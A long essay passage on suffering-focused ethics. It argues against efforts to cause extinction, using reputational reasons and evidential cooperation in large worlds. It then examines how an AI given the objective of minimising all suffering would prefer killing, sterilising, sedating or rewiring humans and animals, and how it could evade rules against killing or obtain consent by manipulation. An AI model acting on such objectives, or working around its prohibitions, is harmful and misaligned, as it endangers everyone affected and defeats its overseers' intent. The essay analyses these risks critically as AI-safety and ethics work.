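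People can oppose every strategy aimed at human extinction and still doubt that humanity's survival will reduce suffering. The effect of survival depends largely on whether another species would settle space in humanity's place, a possibility Knutsson also raises.

Suppose human settlement would cause 100 units of suffering, and there is a 30 per cent chance that another species would take humanity's place. Humanity's survival then leads to less expected suffering only if the other species would cause more than about 333 units. More generally, if p is the chance that another species settles space after human extinction, and x is how many times worse its settlement would be than ours, survival is better only if

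x > 1/p.

This leaves out humanity's chance of relieving suffering elsewhere, including among Earth's wild animals. Nobody knows p or x, so a suffering-focused person might reasonably decide not to spend money on preventing extinction, but that is very different from trying to make extinction more likely.

Most duty-based views would condemn causing extinction but may allow people to spend their money on good causes other than preventing it. Consequentialists can't rely on that distinction, but they still have reasons not to raise the risk of extinction. Doing so would damage the cause of reducing suffering and the prospects for compromise, and it would go against common sense and most moral views. An argument that recommends killing billions of people is also more likely than most to contain a mistake.

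A disaster that fell short of extinction might also leave a crueller society that still went on to settle space, or it might prevent settlement altogether. It would certainly cause immediate suffering, but its effect on long-term suffering is uncertain.

People who doubt that survival is good can work on preventing s-risks instead, but if they say publicly that extinction isn't worth preventing, many listeners may think they want it to happen.

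### How much the reputational argument supports

The main reason to oppose a bombing is that it injures people. The damage it does to a philosophy's reputation is a further reason, which should persuade even someone who thinks that preventing future suffering could justify those injuries.

Extremists can make moderates look reasonable only if the public knows that the two are on different sides. A scientist who wants to vaccinate foxes, for example, may then seem harmless next to someone who wants to end all life. But after Palm Springs, some journalists didn't distinguish between promortalism, antinatalism and negative utilitarianism, and the differences between suffering-focused views are even less familiar.

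Concern for reputation can also tempt people to hide what they believe. A negative utilitarian who thinks an empty world would be best might never mention it, and critics who found out would have good reason to wonder what else that person was hiding. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt recommend being much more honest than ordinary morality requires, including stating important arguments against your own views. By that standard, suffering-focused writers should discuss the world destruction argument openly and explain why they reject violence, even if hostile readers quote only the argument.

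Reputational damage depends on what other people can see, so the argument is weakest against acts that nobody would trace or that would leave nobody to react. Someone who was sure of never being caught, or of ending all life at once, would need some other reason to refrain. Secrecy is harder than a would-be attacker may expect, though. Authorities in Poland detained the second suspect less than two weeks after the Palm Springs bombing.

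## Does cooperation with agents beyond our reach add a further reason?

Reputation restrains people only if someone finds out what they did, and bargaining restrains them only if the other side has power or something to offer. A suffering-focused group that nobody could see or stop would lose both reasons for restraint. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would still give such a group a reason to cooperate. Its supporters think that our respecting other people's values is evidence that agents in distant parts of the universe respect ours, even though we can never meet or affect them.

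The idea comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which combines a puzzle about rational choice with the probable size of the universe.

### Cooperation between similar reasoners

If the two clubs at the university fair expect to meet again, each has a reason to help organise the fair instead of working only on its own booth. If they meet only once and can't communicate, they face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the usual advice is for each to work only on its own booth.

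Now imagine that an exact copy of you runs the other club in an identical situation. You can't influence your copy, but you will both make the same decision. Your club therefore scores 10 if you both organise the fair and 7.5 if you both work on your booths.

Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. Your decision doesn't affect your copy, so this theory still favours the booth. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act a with the highest E[U | a], which is how well you would expect things to go, by your own standards, if you learned that you had chosen a. If you learned that you had organised the fair, you would know that your copy had too, so this theory favours organising.

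The other person doesn't have to be an exact copy of you. Let g be how much more likely the other club is to organise if you do than if you don't. Organising lowers your score by 10 whatever the other club does, and the other club's organising raises it by 12.5. Evidential decision theory therefore favours organising if 12.5g is greater than 10, so g must be above 0.8, or 80 percentage points, and few real people are alike enough for that.

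The requirement is much weaker when there are more players. Oesterheld adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation "superrationality" in 1983. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike about strange problems, each receive a letter and reply in private. Each can cooperate, which gives $2 to every other player, or defect and keep $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. On evidential decision theory, cooperating is better if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, which means raising the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by about 13 percentage points.

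This reasoning fails if you already know what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You then learn almost nothing more about them from your own choice, so the simplest form of evidential decision theory favours defecting. People on Earth usually have plenty of other evidence about each other, and Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for their dealings. It matters much more for agents we can't observe.

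### From twenty players to a universe

Oesterheld's argument for ECL has six steps:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of thinking beings whom we can never observe or affect.
2. Some of them reason about cooperation much as we do but have different values.
3. Some of them care about what happens here, just as some of us care about what happens there.
4. We and they sometimes have a chance to help each other's values at little expense to our own.
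5. If we take such chances, this is evidence that they do too.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, we should expect more of what we value, across the whole universe, if we help other values than if we pursue only our own.

He illustrates this with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can reduce suffering by one more unit, or do 100 units of good by the standards of others, for instance by creating a society of happy people who make art and study science. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art but also wars, loneliness and suffering wild animals. Both gain far more if each promotes the other's values than if each pursues only their own.

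Unlike in ordinary compromise, the help doesn't have to be mutual. Suppose you can help only Bob's values, Bob can help only Carol's, and Carol can help only yours. If the three of you reason alike, your decision to help Bob is evidence that Carol will help you.

Nobody can improve on a rule of cooperation by making an exception for themselves. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis", but the other players have similar reasons to exempt themselves, so if he adopts it, that is evidence that they will do the same. A suffering-focused group that respected other values only until it had the power to end all life would be making the same kind of exception. It should then expect that some distant agents who value wilderness, given a similar opportunity, will fill barren planets with wildlife and ignore the animals' suffering.

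### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose you and many distant agents each choose between two options. Besides you, n agents share your values and n hold another group's. Option A gives 10 points to the agent's own values. Option B gives 7 points to the agent's own values and 6 to the other group's. Each group counts points by its own standard.

If you choose B, your values lose 3 points directly. Your choice also raises the chance that each like-minded agent chooses B by s, which loses your values another 3sn points on average. Finally, it raises the chance that each agent in the other group chooses B by r, which gains your values 6rn points. Option B is therefore better by your own standard if

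6rn > 3(1 + sn).

Dividing by 6n gives r > s/2 + 1/(2n). When n is very large, the last term hardly matters, so B is better if r is more than half of s. The table shows the result when n is one million and s is 2 percentage points:

| r, in percentage points | Points gained from the other group | Points given up by you and like-minded agents | Net result for your values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120,000 | 60,003 | +59,997 |
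| 1.5 | 90,000 | 60,003 | +29,997 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 60,003 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 12,000 | 60,003 | −48,003 |

The evidence about any one agent can be extremely weak. If r and s in the second row were both a thousand times smaller, your values would still gain 90 points and give up only 63. Oesterheld makes the same point about free riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents ignore this kind of reasoning, the rest may be numerous enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

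The ratio of r to s does matter. If the two groups are the same size, r/s is roughly the weight you should give to the other group's values. In this example, option B is worth 7 + 6r/s to you, compared with 10 for option A. When your choice is equally strong evidence about both groups, you should count a point for their values as much as a point for your own.

### Which values would count, and how much?

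Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, considers what people should do differently if they accept this reasoning. He guesses that his decisions give at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, so he should care at least 10 per cent as much about their values as about his own. With a weight of 10 per cent, option B is worth 7.6, so you should choose A. But you should accept an option that gives 9.5 points to your values and 6 to the others', since that is worth 10.1. At this weight, ECL gives you reason to make small sacrifices for large benefits to others.

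It also matters what the distant agents want. An agent who only wants to stay alive gains nothing from our letting anyone else live, so ECL gives weight only to what Finnveden calls universe-wide values, which concern what happens everywhere. Survival, nature and autonomy can all be universe-wide values, but not everyone who cares about them cares in that way:

- **Survival.** Many people think it would be terrible if all life on a planet ended, even one they would never visit. Evolved beings elsewhere may well agree, because evolution favours those who want to survive, although this doesn't show that they want strangers to survive.
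- **Nature.** Someone may think that each flourishing ecosystem makes the universe better, or only that ecosystems of every kind should exist somewhere. In a vast universe, the second wish probably comes true whatever happens on Earth. Oesterheld suggests that concern for biodiversity may work in this way.
- **Autonomy.** Some agents may want beings everywhere to live as they choose. Others believe only that they themselves must never kill or coerce anyone, and our restraint doesn't help them to keep that duty.

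Finnveden thinks the values of other people on Earth are especially good candidates, because we know that at least one evolved species holds them. We can also promote those values by supporting the people who hold them, listening to their advice and avoiding conflict with them.

In the earlier landscape example, removing all the animals is worth 100 points to the suffering reducers, and the compromise is worth 60. If the suffering reducers became so powerful that nobody could stop them, ordinary bargaining would no longer give them a reason to accept the compromise, but ECL might. If a distant group that loves wilderness faces a matching choice, that group's restraint would gain the suffering reducers 95 points, while their own restraint would lose them 40. They should therefore hold back if the ratio of r to s is above 40/95, or about 42 per cent.

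At 10 per cent, one such group isn't enough to change their decision. Five groups of equal size would be, because 5 × 0.1 × 95 = 47.5, which is more than 40. These groups might value wilderness, species, knowledge, happy lives and animals' freedom respectively. ECL therefore counts much more heavily against a plan that nearly everyone else would hate, such as ending all life, than against one that offends a single group. This result depends on all five groups facing matching choices, which is a strong assumption.

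Finnveden's most practical advice is for two groups who think mainly about the long-term future. Some want above all to bring about very good futures, and others want to prevent very bad ones, usually because of the suffering in them. He thinks each group should help the other when a little effort would do a lot of good, choose their work more by what they are good at and less by their values, and avoid gains that would seriously damage the other group's aims. Trying to cause extinction would very clearly violate this advice.

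Finnveden also gives two reasons why ECL could make it less valuable to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI. If we died out, aliens might settle some of the space that we would have settled, or intelligent life might evolve again on Earth, and ECL gives us some reason to care about these newcomers' values too. He estimates that aliens would leave about a third of the space empty, and guesses that there may be only a one-in-three chance that intelligent life wouldn't evolve again. Multiplying these gives about a tenth, so if we cared about the newcomers' values as much as our own, preventing extinction would be only about a tenth as valuable. He thinks a weight above one half for their values is unlikely, so he expects preventing extinction to remain at least half as valuable.

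Finnveden also concludes that ECL may favour suffering-focused work. Human ideas of a wonderful future may be complicated and peculiar to us, while many kinds of beings might agree that agony is bad. If ten times as many agents share our view of suffering as share our view of a good future, but our choices are half as much evidence about what the first group will do, suffering-focused work becomes five times as valuable. Finnveden says he has thought about this less than anything else on his list. The argument would support preventing suffering that others also want to prevent, but not destroying what they value.

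### Agreeing on terms without talking

The example with options A and B treats both groups alike, but if one group is much larger, the same exchange may not benefit both. Suppose there are 1 million suffering-focused agents and 10 million with other values. If everyone chooses B, the suffering-focused values lose 3 million points and gain 60 million, but the other values lose 30 million and gain only 6 million. The larger group has no reason to accept, so the smaller one shouldn't expect it to.

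Treutlein's *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem to find which terms the agents could accept. In this case, both groups gain if all the suffering-focused agents choose B and between 5 and 20 per cent of the others do. Under Nash's rule for choosing a deal, 12.5 per cent of the others choose B, and the suffering-focused values gain 4.5 million points on balance while the other values gain 2.25 million.

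Distant agents can't negotiate, so they have to arrive at the same terms independently. Treutlein thinks they might all settle on Nash's bargaining rule. His model also allows for agents who are unsure about each other's values and circumstances. The less confident they are that a potential partner exists, the less they can expect to gain.

Oesterheld had already argued that everyone should pursue the same weighted mixture of all the cooperators' values, because people who favour their own values miss some gains. Suppose two agents must each choose between 10 points for themselves and 11 for the other. Both do better if both give, but if each values their own points 20 per cent more, neither will give. Treutlein agrees that a fully efficient compromise requires a common mixture, but he objects to setting the weights simply by putting everyone's values on a standard scale, because this implicitly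 determines how the gains are divided.

He leaves two problems open. One is that the cooperation might be unstable, because some cooperators might do better by making a separate compromise among themselves. For example, people who want to reduce suffering and people who want to promote happiness might find it easier to combine their aims with each other's than with those of people who love wilderness. If they formed their own group, nature would lose its protection.

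The other problem is that agents may disagree about the default, meaning what each would do without ECL. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, give an example in which someone can keep a dollar and also give us a dollar, at no cost to themselves. We might think they would do this anyway. They might think the default is to keep their dollar and give us nothing, so that the gift counts as cooperation. The two sides would then disagree about how much each has given up, and they couldn't talk to each other to settle it.

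### Should choices count as evidence?

Causal decision theorists can accept all six steps of Oesterheld's argument and still deny that it gives you a reason to cooperate. They can grant that your choice may be evidence about distant agents, but they don't think evidence of a good outcome is a reason to act unless the act helps cause that outcome. On their view, someone who chooses option B gives up 3 points and gets nothing in return.

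This is a common position among philosophers. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take one or two boxes after a reliable predictor has filled them according to what it expects you to take. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes, the causal answer, and about 20 per cent favoured taking only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

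The best-known objection to evidential decision theory involves an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects the throat, so everyone should chew it, with or without the gene. But most people who chew gum have the gene, so chewing it is evidence that you have the gene, and evidential decision theory seems to advise against chewing. Oesterheld replies that the gene presumably works by making people want gum. If you decide by thinking about the evidence instead, your decision is only weak evidence about whether you have the gene. The connection is much closer between two agents who decide by the same reasoning, because one's conclusion is direct evidence of the other's.

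Causal decision theory also gives strange results. Nguyen and Aldred describe a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which you must take one of two bets on whether the past state of the world has caused you to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if it has and loses $1 if it hasn't. The second wins $1 if it has and loses $10 if it hasn't. You can't change the past, and the first bet pays better either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. But anyone who takes the first bet is certain to lose $1, and anyone who takes the second is certain to win $1. This is good evidence that causal reasoning can go wrong, but it doesn't show that evidential reasoning is reliable enough to govern how we treat other people's values.

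People who are unsure which theory is right might still cooperate because the stakes are so much larger if the evidential theory is true. In the second row of the table, option B gains 29,997 points on the evidential theory and loses 3 on the causal one. If a point is worth the same on both theories, which is disputable, anyone who gives the evidential theory more than a 1-in-10,000 chance should choose B. Nguyen and Aldred share the common discomfort with gambling on a theory one finds absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in the causal theory.

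Adding up the points runs into another problem if the universe is infinite. If infinitely many agents each get one point, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if they each get two. Nguyen and Aldred answer that infinity causes this problem for nearly every attempt to compare outcomes, not just for ECL.

### Do we know what distant agents want?

Oesterheld thinks that biology and human culture give us at least weak evidence about the values of distant cooperators. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler doubts that this evidence is good enough to act on. He accepts ECL in theory, but thinks that before changing what they do, people would need to know the values of the agents whose decisions match theirs, how common each value is among those agents, and how to help.

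The agents who matter for ECL may also be unusual, because Oesterheld's argument requires them to judge acts by their results, care about places they will never reach, and take this kind of reasoning seriously. Such agents might value nature or autonomy less than most thinking beings do. Buhler concludes that someone who changes their priorities to help distant agents is more likely to make a mistake than to gain anything.

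Nguyen and Aldred recommend taking actions that would be good by many different standards and leaving the details to people who know more. This advice works better for extinction than for most other questions. We might need to know a great deal about distant agents' values to choose between funding art and funding science, but we need to know much less to expect that most of those agents oppose ending all life. We still can't be sure how many oppose it, or how strongly.

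### Do we correlate mainly with people who share our values?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In the example with options A and B, this makes r small compared with s. If r is a tenth of s, as in the last row of the table, choosing B loses 48,003 points by your values. Adding more agents doesn't help, because the losses grow along with the gains.

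Buhler's explanation is that two agents usually decide alike because they have similar genes, experiences or ways of thinking, which also shape what they value. He compares agents to animals, which usually look alike because they share an ancestor and only occasionally because they evolved the same features separately. He also thinks the match between two people's decisions is fragile, since even the same person may reach a different conclusion before and after lunch.

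Oesterheld replies that people with almost any values can use the same decision theory. Finnveden adds that the argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever you value, so if a suffering-focused person and a lover of wilderness each decide by following it, one's decision should be good evidence about the other's. But he also takes the objection seriously, because your decision may give you the most evidence about people who are especially similar to you, and your values may be an important part of that similarity. His estimate of at least 10 per cent averages over this uncertainty.

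Which of them is right depends largely on what causes the decision. Someone who leaves a population of animals alone because the argument for ECL convinces them gets evidence about how everyone who considers that argument will act, whereas someone who does it because their horror of suffering happens to be mild that day gets evidence mainly about other suffering-focused people on similar days. Most real decisions probably involve some of both, and it is hard for the person deciding to tell which influence was stronger.

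Nguyen and Aldred suggest that you could commit now to promoting the combined values of everyone with whom you cooperate in this way, instead of judging each opportunity separately. Agents in very different circumstances could all consider that commitment, so your decision to make it would be evidence about what many more of them decide. A commenter doubts that this works, because intending to help doesn't bind your future self. When an opportunity comes, you will decide again, and that decision may be evidence only about others in the same concrete situation. Nguyen and Aldred also mention, but disagree with, unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ too much for ECL to matter at all.

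Researchers still disagree about how much ECL matters. According to Nguyen and Aldred, Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL is about as valuable to him as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. DiGiovanni has since said that his criticism "basically holds up", though he doesn't consider the topic especially important. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is not one of its current research priorities.

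If the ratio of r to s were 1 per cent instead of 10, the landscape example would need 43 groups with matching choices instead of five before the suffering reducers had reason to hold back. At that ratio, ECL would hardly ever change a decision about a single landscape. It could still count against ending all life, which almost every other group would oppose, but only for someone who already accepts evidential decision theory and cares about what happens in places they will never see.

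## Could an AI told to minimise all suffering spare humans?

An advanced AI might not accept the reasoning behind evidential cooperation. How it would treat people depends mainly on its objective, the rule it uses to rank outcomes before trying to bring about the best one.

Someone horrified by the suffering in nature might want to give a very capable AI the objective of minimising all suffering. Let s₁ be all the suffering that one being will undergo from now on, s₂ the suffering of another, and so on for every sentient being that will ever live. The AI then has to make

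S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

as small as possible. This is strict negative utilitarianism in the form of an instruction. Happiness doesn't count, so none of the terms can be negative and S can't fall below zero. The only world certain to reach zero is one with no beings that can suffer, because any such being might suffer at some point.

The formula includes both mice and people because both can suffer. If the mice in a valley will suffer 2,000 units, the people 300 and the people's farm animals 500, removing the mice lowers the total from 2,800 to 800. Removing the farm animals as well lowers it to 300, if the people never keep animals again. Removing the people then lowers it to zero, so the AI has no reason to spare them.

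In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) think that an AI that minimises only human suffering would find a way to kill all humans painlessly. They compare it to a genie with enormous power that does exactly what it is told, without common sense. People who wanted to destroy humanity painlessly, as R. N. Smart's ruler could, would very likely fail, which gives them a reason not to try. The more capable an AI is, the less this reason applies to it.

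Anyone who would accept this objective for a forest but not for a town has to explain the difference. If a forest without mice is better simply because nobody suffers there, so is a town without people. A classical utilitarian might consistently want to remove only the mice, because they think most mice have bad lives and most people have good ones. But that view depends on weighing happiness against suffering, which an AI that minimises S doesn't do.

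In *The real AI nightmare*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Brian Kateman, a campaigner for eating fewer animal products, argues for "sentient alignment", or AI that acts in the interests of all sentient beings. He accepts that this might mean "destroying nonessential ecosystems to reduce wild animal suffering". His proposal differs from minimising all suffering because beings have other interests too. The word "nonessential" also implicitly excludes whatever people need from destruction. An AI that only minimised suffering would have no reason to treat any ecosystem or town as essential.

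### Could people survive under this objective?

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could keep people happy using very few of its resources, perhaps by turning part of the Earth into a Garden of Eden, and that a sane sentient being has no obvious reason to kill others who don't threaten it. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI would want the resources people use. But an AI told to minimise all suffering would judge outcomes by how much suffering they contain, so it would prefer an empty garden to one where anyone ever had a toothache.

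People might survive if the AI could make them unable to suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) explores two ways engineers might build conscious machines that don't suffer. One is to let the machine stop identifying with a self, as some meditators try to do. The other is to change its model of itself so that unwanted outcomes don't have to feel bad. The paper leaves open whether either would work without making the machine perform worse.

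If an AI could do something similar to human brains, it could eliminate suffering without killing anyone. But it would have no reason to prefer these altered people to an empty world, and it would prefer the empty world if there were even a slight chance that the alteration would fail.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI with such a rigid objective is unrealistic. Forcing an AI to ignore every line of thought that doesn't serve one measure would make it less creative and less intelligent, and an AI that tried to eliminate every possible obstacle could never finish listing its options. The paper concludes that such an AI is astronomically unlikely to be able to exterminate humanity. This may be a good reason to doubt that anyone could build such an AI, but it doesn't change which outcome would best meet the objective. An AI could also do enormous harm without anticipating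 every obstacle.

### Leaving humans out, or giving them more weight

One way to exempt people is to leave their suffering out of the sum, but the AI would still have a reason to act against them because they would cause animals to suffer. Another way is to give human suffering more weight than animal suffering. The table gives the totals for the valley under each rule. It assumes that if the AI removes all the animals but leaves the people, the people may start keeping animals again, which adds 50 units on average.

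| Option | All suffering counts equally | Human suffering doesn't count | Human suffering counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone | 2,800 | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Remove the mice | 800 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Remove the mice and farm animals | 350 | 50 | 3,050 |
| Remove everyone, including the people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing everyone is the best option under all three rules. If human suffering doesn't count, the AI could spare people only if it were certain that they would never harm an animal again. It would also have no reason to prefer killing them painlessly, though it would have one under the original objective. We could leave out any animal suffering that people cause as well, but then the AI would ignore factory farming, which few people who want to reduce suffering would accept.

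Giving human suffering more weight makes matters worse for people, because it gives the AI a stronger reason to end their suffering by killing them. To protect people, we would have to give weight to something else, such as their lives or their plans. We would then need to explain why people's lives deserve more weight than those of mice. The ability to suffer can't be the reason, since mice can suffer too.

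### Forbidding the AI to kill

A rule against killing people removes the AI's best option but doesn't change how it ranks the others. It could still sterilise everyone, so that humanity would die out in about a century, or keep everyone permanently sedated.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) discusses several such "perverse instantiations", which satisfy an instruction but defeat its purpose. Two of them, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, are responses to the instruction "make all people happy". An AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody unhappy, or forcibly lobotomise everyone. If we also forbade sterilisation, sedation and surgery, the AI would turn to whatever we had forgotten to forbid, such as withholding medicine or persuading people not to have children.

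Rules also have to deal with risk. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that could never take such a risk couldn't act at all. Suppose a rule instead allowed any act with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. An AI that took 2,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-2,000 chance, would obey the rule and still have about a 63 per cent chance of killing everyone.

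A simple threshold also gives no guidance when it forbids every option. An AI that has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction must choose the thousand deaths, but the threshold forbids both. Philosophers have proposed more sophisticated rules, but D'Alessandro says none has gained wide acceptance.

We would also have to decide whom the rule protects. If it protects only people, we need a reason for leaving out mice. If it protects mice too, the AI can't kill the wild animals whose suffering it was meant to minimise, although it might still sterilise them.

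### Counting happiness as well

An AI could be told to maximise happiness minus suffering. If the people in a valley will have 900 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, they add 600 to the total, so the AI has a reason to spare them. It would lose this reason if it gave suffering at least three times as much weight as happiness.

But the replacement argument applies again here, because the AI may be able to create beings happier than we are. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience forever. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) calls matter arranged to produce the most pleasure "hedonium". Human brains are far from the best arrangement for producing pleasure, so the AI would kill us all to make more hedonium.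 Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, doesn't think it would be catastrophic in itself, impartially considered, if another form of conscious intelligent life replaced our species.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests setting aside a small corner of the universe for people, even if the result is slightly worse overall. D'Alessandro quotes him as admitting that anyone who prefers this doesn't always put morality first. The 2021 paper discusses a version in which humans and animals would have a whole galaxy.

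This solution works much better for an AI maximising happiness than for one minimising suffering. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, leaving us one would reduce total happiness by about a billionth. But if it had removed all suffering elsewhere, our galaxy would contain all the suffering that remained, and a strict suffering minimiser would still have a strong reason to empty it too.

Counting happiness also protects animals. If a person's pleasure counts, so does a mouse's, and the AI should remove a population only if its members' lives are bad on balance. To justify removing wild animals but keeping people, we would need evidence that the animals' lives are bad and ours are good. Nobody has that evidence for most species, and a more knowledgeable AI might find that our lives are worse than we think.

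### Requiring consent

We could also forbid the AI to kill, sterilise or alter anyone without their consent. This protects most adults, even those whose lives contain more bad than good. But if the AI were allowed to influence people's desires, it might get their consent by first changing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that an AI told to satisfy human desires might rewire everyone to want nothing but to lie quietly on the ground.

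Babies and people with severe dementia can't consent, and neither can people who don't exist yet. An AI that required consent for everything that affects a person might even conclude that nobody may have children, since nobody consents to being born.

Animals can't consent either, so anyone who relies on consent has to say what we owe to them. A sensible rule is that the AI may do to beings that can't consent only what they would presumably accept if they understood, which is how parents and vets already try to act. A fox would presumably accept protection from a painful disease, but not death, unless its life were very bad. Animals would then have much of the protection that people have. This rule is more sensible than letting the AI do whatever it likes to such beings, which would allow it to remove every wild animal and would leave babies unprotected too. It is also more sensible than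 making the AI leave them all alone, because then it couldn't vaccinate a fox or treat a sick child.

Moret develops a similar idea in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He starts from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had much longer to think, and extends it to all sentient beings. Unlike adding up suffering, this approach also counts a being's wish to go on living. Moret finds it implausible that these better-informed wishes would favour killing everyone and replacing them. He admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after so much reflection, and it isn't obvious what people would want either.

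### Metzinger's benevolent AI

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined an AI that concludes, from our own values, that humans would be better off not existing. Nobody gives it the objective of minimising suffering. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), it reasons as follows:

1. It is far better than people at science and at moral reasoning, and it fully respects our interests and values.
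2. It discovers that sentient beings suffer much more than they realise, and that biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad.
3. It finds that people can't see this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to go on living.
4. It notices that suffering feels more urgent than joy, and that most people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
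5. It concludes that it should minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness.
6. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interests of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

Metzinger says the scenario is "not a prediction" and gives it no probability. He claims only that it can be described without contradiction and that it helps people think about the ethics of AI. The AI tries to make people's own moral intuitions consistent. It hasn't discovered objective moral facts, since Metzinger doesn't believe there are any. Nor would it necessarily kill anyone, since antinatalists, as Metzinger points out, generally ask only that people stop having children.

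He admits that the claim about how bad life is "might be false", or that we could make it false. In what he calls Scenario 2, the AI helps us change our brains so that our lives are good on balance, or we no longer suffer. He thinks wild animals would still suffer even then, and perhaps not even a superintelligence could free them. If the AI tried to persuade us to die out, he expects people would immediately declare war on it.

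Metzinger's practical proposal is much more modest. *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial consciousness. This would prevent new kinds of beings from suffering without ending any existing life.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that the scenario accounts only for whether experiences feel good or bad, and not for people's goals or what gives their lives meaning. Someone who wants to finish a book or see a grandchild grow up may reasonably want to live even if their bad experiences outweigh the good ones.

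Gloor also argues that the AI's conclusion depends on how its makers define ethics. If it learned our values from our choices, it would never conclude that our wish to live is a bias. If it worked out what we would want after reflection, it would have to resolve conflicts between our values, and there are many ways to do that. If most people violently rejected its conclusion and it couldn't persuade them by honest argument, it might only have found its makers' interpretation of what we should value.

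The scenario leads Gloor to ask whether we should rule out such a conclusion in advance. If we do, we might be protecting a prejudice, as people often have in the past, but otherwise we have to accept that an AI could find that our continued existence is a mistake. His objections make Metzinger's conclusion much less likely to follow from human values, but they don't show that it couldn't. The scenario therefore gives us a reason not to rely on an AI's benevolence alone to keep us alive.

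### Can an exemption for people be principled?

The best case for exempting humans rests on autonomy and rights. A person can make plans, judge their own life and refuse to give it up. If people have a right to life, killing someone who wants to live wrongs that person, however much suffering it prevents. This explains why a doctor may not kill an unhappy patient who wants to live. Intelligent aliens or machines could have the same right, so the exemption doesn't favour our own species.

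Which animals have the right depends on what it is based on. If it is based on governing one's own life by reasons, most animals lack it, but so do babies. If it is based on an interest in continuing to live, all or nearly all people have it, but many animals plausibly do too. So it is hard to find a capacity that protects every human and no animal.

Species membership would separate humans from animals perfectly. D'Alessandro discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which wise and benevolent aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought that we should resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. Loyalty can give people a reason to resist such an AI, or never to build it, but it doesn't make our suffering different from an animal's in any way that an impartial judge should recognise.

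Rights also protect people only if they limit what the AI itself may do. An AI that instead minimised the total number of rights violations might kill everyone now to prevent far more murders later.

Even a limit on the AI's own acts may not protect humans. D'Alessandro describes an AI that thinks causing harm matters much more than providing benefits. Having a child causes someone to experience both pain and pleasure, so the AI concludes that creating people is wrong unless their lives will be enormously better than neutral. It wouldn't kill everyone just to stop them from having children. But it might expect people to use it to create perhaps 10²³ new beings as they settle space. If its rule is to minimise its own future wrongs, it might painlessly kill all 10 billion or so people alive to prevent this.

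D'Alessandro's example depends on a particular reading of duty, though several philosophers defend that reading. The example would not apply to a rule that forbids killing now, whatever the AI might do later, but the problem of risk would remain.

An exemption for humans can therefore be principled, but an AI that followed it would no longer be minimising all suffering. It would be reducing suffering within limits that come from a different moral idea, much as the pluralists Wolf and Mayerfeld recommend for people. Those limits would probably protect many animals too, unless they were based on membership of our species.

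### Why people who care only about humans have a stake in this

How an AI treats wild animals should matter even to people who don't care about animals. If an AI learns to end animal suffering by killing animals, with an exception for people, then only that exception protects people. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it fails, because the AI misapplies it or comes to think it arbitrary. With 8 billion people alive, that means 80 million expected deaths. If the AI has learned instead that it shouldn't kill any being that wants to live, whatever its species, that rule would still protect people even if a special rule for humans failed.

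For someone who cares only about humans, the obvious alternative is an AI that ignores animals altogether, which would avoid this particular danger. But many people care about animals, so an AI that learns human values will probably learn some concern for animal suffering, and it matters what form that concern takes.

Moret also argues that excluding animals is hard to justify. He asks us to imagine an AI that follows only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Everyone else would count only as far as those people cared about them. Most of us would reject such an AI, even if we hoped that men or the executive would be kind.

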